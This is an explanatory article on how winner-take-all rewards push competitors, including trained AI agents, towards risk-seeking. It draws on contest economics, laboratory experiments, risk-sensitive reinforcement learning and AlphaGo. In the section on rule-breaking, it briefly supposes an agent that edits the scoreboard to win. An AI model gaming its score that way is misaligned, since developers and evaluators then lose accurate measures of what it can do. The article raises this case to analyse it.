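# Tournament incentives and risk-seeking in AI agents trained to win

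## Why paying for first place differs from paying for performance

A tournament, or contest, rewards competitors for their rank rather than their absolute result. A sprinter gets the same gold medal for winning by a metre or by a centimetre. If only first place earns anything, the tournament is winner-take-all. Economists have studied tournaments since the early 1980s, mostly as a way to pay people. Tournaments are now also found in artificial intelligence, where game-playing programs learn from wins and losses, developers rank language models by head-to-head comparison, and companies compete for the lead. A competitor in a tournament can sometimes gain by making its results more variable, even if its average result gets worse. Whether it gains depends on exactly how the reward depends on results.

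### Pay by rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a firm would pay by rank. In their model, two workers each produce an output equal to skill plus luck. Each decides early in life how much skill to acquire, at a cost, but can't control the luck. The firm can pay a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per unit of output, or announce two prizes in advance, W₁ for whoever produces more and W₂ for the other, whatever the margin. Under the prizes, a worker keeps investing until the cost of a little more skill equals (W₁ − W₂) × g(0), where g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave two equally skilled workers in a near tie. Investment therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, and a wider gap increases it. If workers care only about their average earnings, competition between firms sets the gap at a level where prizes and piece rates produce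 exactly the same investment in skill.

Paying by rank is also practical, because it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how well anyone did. Ranking also removes the effect of luck that affects everyone equally, such as a bad year for the whole industry. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, by Green and Stokey, proves that for risk-averse workers the best tournament is better than the best individual contracts when this shared luck varies enough, but worse when there is none.

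The 1981 model assumes that workers choose their average output but not its variance. Lazear and Rosen remarked in a footnote that this restriction made no difference to their result for risk-neutral workers. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let workers choose both and found that they take excessive risk and make little effort. The formula above suggests why these go together. The more the result depends on luck, the less likely an extra unit of skill is to decide it, and the less reason anyone has to work for that unit.

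### What a trained agent maximises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The program follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action in each situation. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Over many runs this raises the average reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the conjecture, on which much of the field rests, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected value of a running sum of rewards.

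Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a policy that reliably earns a reward of 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Many people would prefer the reliable one. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises expected value, so it chooses the other, which averages 5.5. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent to variability, whereas a risk-seeking agent would favour a more variable outcome even if its average were the same or lower. Risk neutrality can still be a problem because, as *R2L* (2025) notes, a policy can do well on average and be highly unreliable.

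Engineers can make an agent risk-seeking, usually by replacing the plain average of the reward R with (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where E is the average over runs. A positive β makes the agent risk-seeking, a negative β makes it risk-averse, and as β approaches zero the formula becomes the plain average. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a learning rule that approximates this objective. The agents had to cross a small grid to reach a prize worth one point. They lost a point for each step spent in water, and half the time a wind blew them in a random direction. The risk-averse agent took the long way round, the neutral agent took a middle path, and the risk-seeking agent took the shortest route, right beside the water. Time spent in the water rose steadily with β, and the neutral agent had the best average score.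 The experiment had no opponent, so the risk-seeking came entirely from the objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to language models, but it has to be added deliberately, because the default objective is risk-neutral.

### Neutral about reward, not about score

A risk-neutral agent can still end up gambling because its score differs from its reward. The score is what the agent achieves, such as points, profit or a lap time. The reward is what training gives the agent for that score. An agent that is neutral about risk in its reward is also neutral about risk in its score only if the reward rises in a straight line with the score.

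The cleanest way to see this is with a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more variable and leaves their average alone. Many models of contests give competitors exactly this freedom, letting them pick any distribution of results with a given average. *Distributional Competition* (2026) drops the fixed average and lets them pick any distribution at all, at a cost. Take a sure score of 10 and spread it into 5 or 15 at even odds. The average score is still 10. The average reward depends on the payment rule:

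| Reward for a score s | Sure 10 | 5 or 15 at even odds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (straight line) | 10 | 10 | equal |
| s² (convex) | 100 | 125 | spread |
| √s (concave) | 3.16 | 3.05 | sure |
| 1 if s is at least 12, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | spread |
| 1 if s is at least 8, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | sure |

A convex reward gets steeper as the score rises, so gaining five points adds more reward than losing five points takes away. A concave reward flattens as the score rises, so the loss matters more. With a step reward, gambling can't lower the reward of an agent whose safe score falls short of the step, and it can't raise the reward of an agent already over it.

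A reward for first place is a step function of performance, because it jumps when the agent passes its best rival and is flat everywhere else. Lazear and Rosen called the tournament a "highly nonlinear" transformation of output, and noted that paying a worker for beating a fixed standard creates the same kind of incentive as paying for beating a rival. In a tournament, however, the rivals' results decide where the step falls, and the agent usually doesn't know those results in advance. It may also learn during play whether it is ahead or behind, which changes how much risk it should take as play continues.

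Silver and co-authors, in a passage quoted by *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), wrote that a single stream of numerical rewards can represent risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences. But Skalse and Abate show that if each step's reward depends only on the current situation and action, then in general no choice of step rewards will add up to a curved function of the total score. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on the agent's score so far, which the current situation might not include. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case and note that letting the reward also depend on the missing history solves the problem. In most games, the final position already includes the scores, so a single reward at the end can follow any curve or step the designer chooses.

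### A worked example

Suppose every rival scores 10 for certain. You can also take a certain 10, or gamble on 18 or 0 at even odds. The gamble averages 9, so unlike a mean-preserving spread, it lowers the average as well as adding variance. If your reward is your score, the 10 is the better choice. Now suppose that only first place earns a prize, and that ties split it equally.

| | Take 10 | Gamble on 18 or 0 |
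|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10 | 9 |
| Expected share of the prize, one rival | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected share of the prize, two rivals | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected share of the prize, nine rivals | 1/10 | 1/2 |

Gambling and playing safe are equally likely to win against one rival who plays safe, but gambling is five times as likely to win against nine. Each added rival lowers the safe choice's chance of winning because one more competitor shares the tie, while the gamble still wins whenever it scores 18. A large field therefore makes even very bad gambles attractive. With nine rivals, a one-in-five chance of scoring 18 averages only 3.6 points but wins twice as often as playing safe. This advantage lasts only while the others play safe. If all ten take the original gamble, each again has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and the average score drops from 10 to 9.

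Winner-take-all rewards do not always favour variance. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) gives a pair of contrasting gambles. Against one rival who scores 1 for certain, a gamble that scores 1.5 two times in three and 0 otherwise wins two-thirds of the time, while a gamble that scores 2.5 one time in three and 0.25 otherwise wins only a third of the time. Both average 1, so both are mean-preserving spreads of the sure 1, but only how often the result beats the rival matters. A spread that produces rare, large successes and frequent, small failures is therefore a poor choice against a single opponent. It can be a good choice against more opponents who all take the sure 1. In a group of four, the safe choice is worth a quarter of the prize, while the long shot still wins a third of the time.

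### Three things that look like variance-seeking

Exploration is the behaviour most easily mistaken for risk-seeking. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, so its behaviour during training is erratic by design. The two also overlap mathematically. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a risk-seeking objective, with β above zero, to make language models explore more widely. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) rewards the best of several tries and distinguishes this from methods meant mainly to encode a risk preference. Researchers can test for risk-seeking by freezing the finished policy, switching exploration off, and checking whether the agent still accepts a lower average score for a wider spread of scores. Even then, exploration during training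 can affect the agent's choices. In a second experiment by Delétang and colleagues, agents chose repeatedly between a certain payment and a random one, and the supposedly risk-neutral agent slightly favoured the certain payment. The researchers attributed this to noisy exploration during training.

Effort and skill raise average performance, so a racing agent that starts to win more may just have become faster. Contest theory doesn't settle whether to expect more effort or more risk-taking. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let contestants choose both their effort and their luck, as Hvide did, and found that giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort.

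Competition can even make people more cautious. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) had laboratory subjects guess whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Turning cards over made a guess safer but left less for later guesses. When subjects knew nothing about their peers, those under competitive pay gathered more evidence than those under noncompetitive pay. When they could see their peers' choices and results, those under competitive pay gathered less. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Nieken in which subjects did not choose the highest level of risk, although theory predicted they would. These findings don't necessarily apply to trained agents, which lack human emotions such as nervousness and pride, but they are a reason not to predict behaviour from the prize structure alone.

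Risk-seeking is different from rule-breaking. An agent that finds a way to edit the scoreboard wins every time, with no variance, while an agent that stakes everything on a long shot may be following the rules. Wanting to win can lead an agent to do either, and cheating is also a gamble when it could get the agent disqualified. But a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

### Where the incentive acts

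In the cases so far, training rewards the agent for winning, so its policy shifts towards whatever wins. The incentive can also affect an agent that was never rewarded for winning.

Selecting only the top scorer is one way to favour gambling. Suppose a developer trains a hundred agents on plain score and keeps the one that scores highest on a single test. Ninety-five of them score 10 every time. The other five, by some accident of training, take a gamble that scores 18 or 0 with equal odds. The chance that at least one of the five scores 18, so that the developer keeps a gambler, is 31 in 32. Dekel and Scotchmer analyse an evolutionary version of this. Each member of a large population has a fixed lottery that it did not choose. The population is divided into random groups, and the member with the highest draw in each group leaves all the offspring. In sufficiently large groups, riskier lotteries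 take over if they offer a better chance of a top result, but in small groups they need not.

A company that gains mainly by being first also faces a winner-take-all problem, whatever its agents learn from. Dekel and Scotchmer cite the economist Jean Tirole for the view that patent races favour riskier research, in the sense used here of a mean-preserving spread. In that case people take the gamble, for instance by releasing a system early or betting on an untested method, and the system itself may be risk-neutral. Conversely, a laboratory with no competitors can reward an agent only for winning. So before attributing a champion agent's gambling to its reward, a researcher needs to know how many other agents the developer discarded.

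## How much variance competitors choose in a contest

Most competitors and their rivals can choose among many gambles, and the value of each gamble depends on what the rivals do. This makes the calculation harder than a choice between a safe score and one fixed gamble. Economists have worked out how much variance remains once all competitors have adjusted to one another. For a winner-take-all contest, the answer is a single formula, and its derivation shows why competitors gamble heavily but not without limit.

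### The winner-take-all equilibrium

Suppose n contestants compete for one prize. Each chooses a probability distribution over non-negative scores with an average of m. This means the contestants are equally able, and each can take any fair gamble in which it can't lose more than it has. The contest then draws one score from each distribution, and the highest score wins. Roger Myerson solved this problem in 1993 for political parties dividing a fixed budget of promises among voters, and Kim and colleagues build on the same solution.

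In a symmetric equilibrium, all contestants choose the same distribution of scores, and none can gain by switching to another. Let F(x) be the chance that a contestant scores x or less. A contestant who scores x wins if all n − 1 rivals score less, so its chance of winning is F(x)^(n−1). *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018) shows how this chance must vary with x.

In equilibrium, no single score can have a positive probability. If every contestant had some chance of scoring exactly 10, they might all tie there, and any of them could do better by moving that probability to 10.001, which would barely change their average. The chance of winning therefore has no jumps as the score increases, and a score of zero never wins. The chance of winning also can't get steeper over any range of scores. If it did, a gamble between the two ends of the range would beat any score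 inside it with the same average, so nobody would score inside it. But the chance of winning rises only where rivals score, so it would have to be flat there, which contradicts the assumption that it gets steeper. It can't gradually flatten over a range either, because everyone would then move their probability in that range to one score in the middle, and no single score can have a positive probability.

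With identical contestants, only a straight line is left. Each contestant wins 1/n of the time overall. On a straight line, the average chance of winning equals the chance at the average score, so a score of m wins with probability 1/n. The line is therefore x/(nm), and it reaches certainty at a score of nm. Setting F(x)^(n−1) equal to x/(nm) gives

F(x) = (x/(nm))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and nm.

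To draw a score from this distribution, pick a random number U evenly between 0 and 1 and compute nm × U^(n−1). The average of U^k is 1/(k+1), so the average score is nm/n = m, as the rules require. The average squared score is n²m²/(2n−1), and subtracting m² leaves

variance = m²(n−1)²/(2n−1).

| Contestants | Highest possible score | Median score | Variance | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
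| 2 | 2m | m | 0.33m² | 1.33m |
| 4 | 4m | 0.5m | 1.29m² | 2.29m |
| 10 | 10m | 0.02m | 4.26m² | 5.26m |

Two contestants spread their scores evenly between 0 and 2m, where m is the average score, for a variance of m²/3. Ten contestants choose a much more uneven spread, with half of their scores below 2% of m and a few at several times m. The winner typically scores about five times m, although all ten are equally able.

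### Why the variance grows but stays limited

Because a contestant's average score is fixed, scoring high some of the time means scoring low the rest of the time. As the field grows, the best rival's score rises, and a middling score hardly ever wins. It still counts toward the average, so it leaves less room for high scores. Contestants do better to accept many near-zero scores so that they can get a few large ones.

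The rules allow far more variance than contestants choose in equilibrium. A contestant could score 1,000m one time in a thousand and zero otherwise, which still averages m. But in equilibrium a score of nm is already certain to win, so scoring higher uses up more of the allowed average without raising the chance of winning.

A cautious rival could also exploit extreme gambling. Suppose each of ten contestants scores 10m one time in ten and zero otherwise. Any contestant's nine rivals will then all score zero 39% of the time, so a contestant that switched to a sure m would win that often, nearly quadrupling its chances. Universal caution is just as easy to exploit. If nine contestants take a sure m, the tenth can accept an occasional zero in order to score slightly more than m the rest of the time, and so win almost always.

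In equilibrium, neither trick improves a competitor's chance of winning. Against rivals who follow the formula, every distribution between 0 and nm with an average of m wins 1/n of the time, including one that yields m for certain. The formula therefore predicts the behavior of the whole field, but only weakly predicts what any single competitor will do.

### Selection among fixed gambles

The restraint on extreme gambling comes from rivals who can switch to something safer. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model nobody can switch, because each member of the population inherits a lottery and keeps it. They examined a long-standing conjecture that in winner-take-all games, such as patent races or males competing to mate, risk-takers survive and the risk-averse die out. They found that large groups favour lotteries with a better chance of a top score, which supports the conjecture only in part.

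The earlier choice between a sure 10 and a gamble on 18 or 0 shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose most members of a population inherit the sure 10, a few inherit the gamble, and they compete in random groups of ten. A lone gambler is five times as likely to win as a member of an all-safe group, so gamblers at first multiply about fivefold per generation. Once gamblers are common, a safe player grouped with nine of them wins only when all nine score zero, which happens in one group in 512. Gamblers therefore take over despite their lower average score. In groups of two, the safe player and the gambler each win half the time, so selection favours neither.

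### The share of competitors who win

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, studied contests with several equal prizes in which contestants could widen or narrow a symmetric distribution of scores around a common average. If fewer than half the contestants win, the score needed for a prize is above the average. A wider spread makes that score easier to reach, so everyone should take as much risk as possible. If more than half win, the score needed is below the average and a wider spread makes missing it more likely, so everyone should take as little risk as possible.

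The same dividing line applies to how closely a contestant's results should follow its rivals', with few prizes favouring different results and many prizes favouring similar ones. For example, suppose ten contestants bet on one coin toss and nine choose heads. If there is a single prize, the tenth does best to bet on tails, because it then wins alone half the time, whereas heads would leave it in a ten-way tie. If everyone except the last-placed contestant gets a prize, the tenth does best to bet on heads, because it then misses a prize only one time in ten, compared with half the time for tails.

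All-or-nothing risk-taking arises partly because contestants are allowed only symmetric distributions. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets contestants choose any non-negative distribution with a fixed average, as in the derivation above, and allows any set of prizes. Contestants then always choose an intermediate amount of risk, but the shape of their gamble changes when the share of winners passes one half. With equal prizes, they choose rare large successes and frequent poor scores when fewer than half win, and frequent decent scores and rare disasters when more than half win.

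For a given number of contestants, variance is highest when only the winner gets a prize and lowest when everyone except the last-place contestant gets the same prize. The formula gives a variance of m²/(2n−1) in the second case. Winner-take-all produces (n−1)² times as much variance, or 81 times as much with ten contestants.

In this model, contestants take more risk when prizes are more unequal after subtracting the lowest one, which every contestant is guaranteed. Surprisingly, making the prizes themselves more equal can therefore increase risk-taking. If the prizes are 4, 3, 2 and 1, moving three-quarters of a unit from first prize to last leads contestants to take more risk, because coming last hurts less. Punishing only the last-placed contestant discourages risk-taking, but extending the punishment to others near the bottom encourages it again, because those contestants then lose less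 by falling further.

Fang and colleagues tested the model on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. The markers' scores could add up to no more than 900, so the average could be at most 9. A student could put all 100 markers on 9 or spread them out. Groups of two, four or six played 20 rounds under one prize scheme.

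| Prizes | Predicted standard deviation | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 370, 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 370, 370, 370, 10, 10, 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The four-player schemes came out in the predicted order, although two of the differences between neighbouring schemes were too small to distinguish from chance. Adding two rivals to the two-player contest without adding a prize raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2. Tripling both the winners and the contestants did not raise it, contrary to the prediction. Under winner-take-all, students' distributions leaned towards rare large successes, but much less than predicted. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, likewise found in an experiment that a lower proportion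 of winners led to more risk-taking.

### When competitors also choose how hard to work

The results so far treat the average score as given. In Hvide's model, workers choose both effort and risk, and they take a lot of risk while working little. Jacober and Santos-Pinto explain why in *Less Risk, More Effort*, using a version of the model in which two equally able players see each other's risk before deciding how hard to work.

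Two such players put in equal effort and each win half the time, whatever the risk, but risk changes the return on effort. Suppose each player's luck follows a bell curve and the cost of effort is proportional to the square of effort. If one player doubles the standard deviation of its luck, both players cut their effort by 37%, which lowers each player's cost of effort by 60%. The other player also gains by doubling its own risk, which brings both players' effort down to half its original level. Both players benefit from the added risk, while the organiser gets less work for the same prize.

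Jacober and Santos-Pinto also found an exception for overconfident players. A player that overestimates its own ability sees randomness as a threat to its supposed advantage, so two sufficiently overconfident players both choose low risk. They may then work harder than two realistic players.

The bleak result also depends on letting scores fall without limit. The 2022 version of *Choosing Your Own Luck*, by Kim and colleagues, sets a minimum score of zero, so contestants can gamble only with what their effort has produced. More effort therefore gives them more to gamble with. With n contestants and a prize of 1, each extra unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1/(nx), where x is the rivals' average score. Effort settles where the cost of one more unit equals 1/(nx).

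Access to gambles can raise effort. Without them, contestants have to vary their effort at random, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable level. This variation is wasteful when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Gambling lets contestants keep their effort steady and randomise the result instead. If the cost is the square of effort, Kim and colleagues' formulas imply that gambling lowers average effort in contests of up to five people and raises it in contests of six or more.

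### Is winner-take-all a good design?

In the 2025 version of the same paper, Kim and colleagues show that winner-take-all maximises average effort for a wide range of effort costs. In models without gambling, winner-take-all can produce the most effort or the least, depending on how costs rise. For many of the cost functions Kim and colleagues studied, winner-take-all also gives the highest expected top score, which is what the sponsor of a design competition usually wants.

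*Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* suggests the opposite. Suzuki (2010) models two solvers racing to find a solution first, each choosing between a safe method and a risky one. The safe method takes a time that depends on the solver's capacity, which only that solver knows. The risky method takes a random time, which may be very short or much longer. Suzuki compares this with the race to sequence the human genome, in which the US National Institutes of Health used an established method and the company Celera used a new one.

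Suppose the safe method takes 10 days, while the risky one has a 20% chance of taking 1 day and otherwise takes 100. If one solver uses each method, the first solution arrives after 8.2 days on average. If both use the risky method, it takes about 64 days, because usually neither finishes quickly. An organiser who wants a fast solution therefore wants at most one solver to gamble on the risky method. But a solver that knows it is slow is unlikely to win with the safe method, and one of middling speed may face a faster rival, so both have a reason to gamble. Suzuki proved that when the risky method is usually slow, winner-take-all makes too many solvers gamble, which delays the solution. A second prize can correct this. On easy problems, where the risky method will probably beat even the fastest safe solver, both should gamble and winner-take-all works well.

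Both results hold in their own models, which differ mainly in how gambling affects average performance. Kim and colleagues' contestants take fair gambles, which leave the average unchanged, so an organiser interested in average output loses nothing. Suzuki's risky method can be far slower on average. The models also treat effort differently. Kim and colleagues mainly want a contest to produce effort, while Suzuki's basic model leaves it out, so competition has fewer benefits there. When Suzuki adds a side task that could distract the solvers, competition becomes useful for keeping them on the problem.

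Winner-take-all doesn't always produce more effort than sharing the prizes. If each further unit of effort is harder than the last, Kim and colleagues' 2022 version and Fang and colleagues both find that effort doesn't depend on how the organiser divides a fixed prize fund, as long as last place gets nothing. Winner-take-all then produces the same effort as the other divisions, but the most variance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an organiser who dislikes variable output may want to share the prizes. Liu and Treich (2021), in *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests*, found that winner-take-all always does better than a contest with a separate prize for the bottom performer if contestants are risk-neutral, but can do worse if they are risk-averse and also inclined to take precautions against risk.

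An organiser may care less about effort than about picking the ablest candidate, and free gambling makes that harder too. In Fang and Noe's model, contestants differ in ability. Tougher competition encourages them to gamble, especially the weaker ones, who can then displace stronger candidates by luck. Once competition is fierce enough, adding candidates makes everyone gamble more and no longer improves the expected ability of the winner.

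### What people did when they could buy both skill and luck

Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, studied effort and risk-taking in one experiment. At the University of Copenhagen, 237 people competed in 79 groups of three to fire an imaginary cannon the furthest. They could move the cannon forward, which raised the average distance, or lengthen its barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely. Each could buy up to 30 units of either, at a rising cost. Every group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes, each with prizes totalling 360 Danish crowns.

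| Prizes (crowns) | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Added spread: predicted | Added spread: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Winner-take-all produced more spread than any other scheme, as predicted. It was also supposed to produce more effort, but did so only in comparison with the nearly equal prizes in the last row. This result is evidence against using winner-take-all where extra spread is unwelcome, at least with three contestants who have to pay for spread.

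Players responded to the prizes much less than the theory predicts, and some of their gambling looks like error. They bought spread even in schemes where it lost them money on average. They bought less as they gained experience, and those who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning also bought less, except under winner-take-all, where spread was worth buying. The players who put in the most effort also tended to buy the most spread, so an organiser who excluded the gamblers might also exclude the hardest workers.

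Laboratory evidence for Hvide's prediction is mixed. In the Nieken experiment, as Andersson and colleagues describe it, pairs of players chose high or low variance and then chose their effort. Players who chose high variance did work less. But after 27 rounds, about half the players were still choosing low variance, and players seemed to adjust their effort only to their own risk, not their opponent's.

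People's behavior fits the theory better when their choices are simpler. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka had two players choose simultaneously between a safe strategy and a risky one. Their model predicts that the choice depends on how correlated the two players' risky outcomes are and on the size of any initial lead. Their subjects mostly behaved as predicted. Across these experiments, people usually respond to prizes in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the response is much less reliable.

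### The average is not fixed in training

The assumption that average performance is fixed needs scrutiny when applied to trained agents. It lets economists isolate risk-taking, but the purpose of training is largely to raise the average. A racing agent that starts out crashing on every lap can become faster and steadier at the same time, without having to trade one for the other until much later in training.

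Against rivals who follow the equilibrium formula, a score of x wins with probability x/(nm). An agent's chance of winning therefore depends only on its average score, not on its variance, provided its scores stay between 0 and nm. If its average is 10% higher than theirs, it wins 10% more often. Training against such rivals would in effect teach an agent to raise its average score, even if it were rewarded only for winning. When rivals' scores cluster around one value, however, more variance can greatly raise an agent's chance of winning if it is behind, or greatly lower it if it is ahead.

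In models that include effort, contestants can raise their average performance, but their dislike of effort limits how far they do so. A trained agent has no such dislike unless its designer penalizes effort in the reward, so Hvide's reason for slacking doesn't carry over directly. A related problem might, because wins and losses become a noisier guide to which actions were good when luck decides most results.

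The theory also lets contestants choose any distribution of scores without penalty. A trained agent can choose only among the policies that its task allows and its training can find, and a riskier policy may have a higher or lower average score than a cautious one. In Fang and colleagues' model, the standard deviation of scores grows in proportion to the average, so an agent whose average and standard deviation both double is no more risk-seeking than before. To show that training had made an agent more risk-seeking, a researcher would need to find a less variable policy that the agent could have learned, with an average score at least as high, and show that training had led the agent away from it.

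## How being ahead or behind changes the best amount of risk

The contestants described so far chose their gambles in advance and learned the result only at the end. In most games and races, competitors can see how they are doing and adjust their risk in response. When two sides compete and only winning counts, extra variance helps the side that expects to lose and hurts the side that expects to win.

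### The rule for a win-or-lose reward

One side's final lead, L, is its score minus its opponent's. We assume L follows a bell curve with mean d, the lead the side expects to finish with, and standard deviation s, the spread around that lead. If the side expects to lose, d is negative. The units could be points in a game, metres for a racing drone or months for a company in a race to build AI.

Write L as d + sZ, where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The side wins if L is above zero, which means Z is above −d/s. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this happens with probability

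P(win) = Φ(d/s),

where Φ(z) is the chance that Z falls below z. A larger s moves d/s towards zero, and so moves the chance of winning towards one half from either side.

| Expected final lead | Spread 5 | Spread 10 | Spread 10, at an average cost of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 behind | 2.3% | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 42.1% |
| 10 ahead | 97.7% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

A side that is 10 points behind becomes five times as likely to win if it accepts a gamble that doubles the spread of outcomes but lowers its score by 2 points on average. By the formula, doubling the spread is worthwhile as long as the average loss is smaller than the deficit, which is 10 points here. A leader can also benefit from giving up points, but to reduce the spread. If the spread is 10, a leader who is 10 points ahead and can halve the spread should be willing to give up as many as 5 of those points to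 do so.

Wu (2020) remarks in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that strong players of many strategy games prefer simple options when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing.

The best amount of risk depends on the expected final lead, which can differ from the current lead. A player who is 5 points down but gains half a point per turn on average, with 20 turns left, expects to win by 5 and should play safe. The number of turns left also affects how much the final lead can vary. If each turn adds independent luck with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the final lead is 10 with 100 turns left and 5 with 25 left. An evenly matched player who is 10 points behind has a 15.9% chance of winning with 100 turns left, but only 2.3% with 25 left. *Risk taking in competition* (Ozbeklik and Smith, 2017), a study of 579 professional match-play golf contests,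 accordingly treated standing, holes remaining and differences in ability as separate influences on risk.

A side can win much more often by taking more risk when it is behind than when it is ahead, even if its average score doesn't improve. Suppose two sides start level and the lead changes in many small steps, each equally likely to help either side. One side controls the size of the steps and makes them twice as large when it is behind as when it is ahead. Its average final lead is still zero, but its average winning margin is half its average losing margin. It must therefore win twice as often as it loses, which means winning two-thirds of its games.

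### Bold play

With a symmetric spread of outcomes, the side that is behind can never raise its chances of winning above one half, but with a lopsided gamble it can. A side certain to finish 10 points behind could win 90% of the time by taking a fair gamble that gains 11 points nine times in ten and loses 99 points otherwise. Competitors usually can't take such a gamble because they can't lose more than they have.

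In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers who need to reach a fixed sum. Suppose a gambler has 500 and needs 1,000, and any smaller amount is worthless. On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red pays even money and wins on 18 of the 38 numbers. The best plan using even-money bets is bold play, which means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

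| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 1,000 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.4% | 500 |
| 100 | 37.1% | about 2,450 |
| 10 | 0.5% | about 9,400 |

The casino keeps, on average, one-nineteenth of every amount staked. Small bets keep the gambler playing longer, so the casino takes its share of far more money. If the odds were reversed in the gambler's favour, betting 10 at a time would succeed in 99.5% of cases, and a single bet of 500 in only 52.6%. Similarly, the weaker side in a contest does better with a few large gambles than with many small ones, and the reverse is true for the stronger side.

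### Weightlifters far behind take fewer risks

Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from how well they perform. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that risk-taking first rises and then falls as a lifter's current rank gets worse. Lifters just behind the leaders took greater risks. A working paper, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, reports that risk increases down to sixth place, after which athletes return to safer attempts. Athletes near the top also lifted less successfully than expected.

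Under the simple rule, a side that is further behind should accept an even worse average in return for more spread, so the rule doesn't predict caution at the bottom. But the gain from more spread shrinks as a side falls further behind. Doubling the spread from 5 to 10 adds about 16 percentage points to the chance of winning for a side 7 points behind, 2 points for a side 20 behind, and almost nothing for a side 40 behind. Even a small penalty for failing can then outweigh the gain. For example, a lifter in tenth place may care about finishing ninth, and a lifter who fails every attempt at any one lift gets no total.

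An agent trained only on wins faces no such downsides. But when it is far behind, nearly all moves lead to a loss, so training gives it almost no information about which moves are better.

### Go programs rewarded only for winning

Go shows how this kind of reward affects a trained program. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The second player receives bonus points called komi, usually 7.5, and the half point prevents ties.

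DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. They then improved a copy by having it play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. They wrote that this stage "adjusts the policy towards the correct goal of winning games". Another network learned to predict the winner from a position. During a game, AlphaGo searched through continuations, averaged its estimates of who would win, and played the move it had examined most.

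Training AlphaGo's network on wins narrowed its choice of moves. The network trained by self-play beat the one trained to imitate humans in more than 80% of their games, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A narrower choice of moves doesn't necessarily mean a narrower spread of scores, but nothing here suggests that rewarding wins made AlphaGo erratic.

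In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained afterwards that the program maximised its chances of winning rather than its margin, according to Engadget's *Google’s AlphaGo AI defeats the world’s best human Go player*. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2016) had made the same point during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In his example, AlphaGo would choose a move that wins by 1 point 90% of the time over one that wins by 10 points 80% of the time, because it considers only the probability of winning.

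### Why a winning program gives points away

Commentators noticed that AlphaGo often played slack moves when ahead, which gave up points for no obvious reason. The computer scientist Martin Müller, in his lecture *Mastering the Game of Go*, described AlphaGo as relaxing in the third game against Lee Sedol while keeping a safe lead. Irpan called such moves consolidation, because the program accepts a small, certain loss to avoid the chance of a larger one. Under the formula, a leader should take this kind of insurance.

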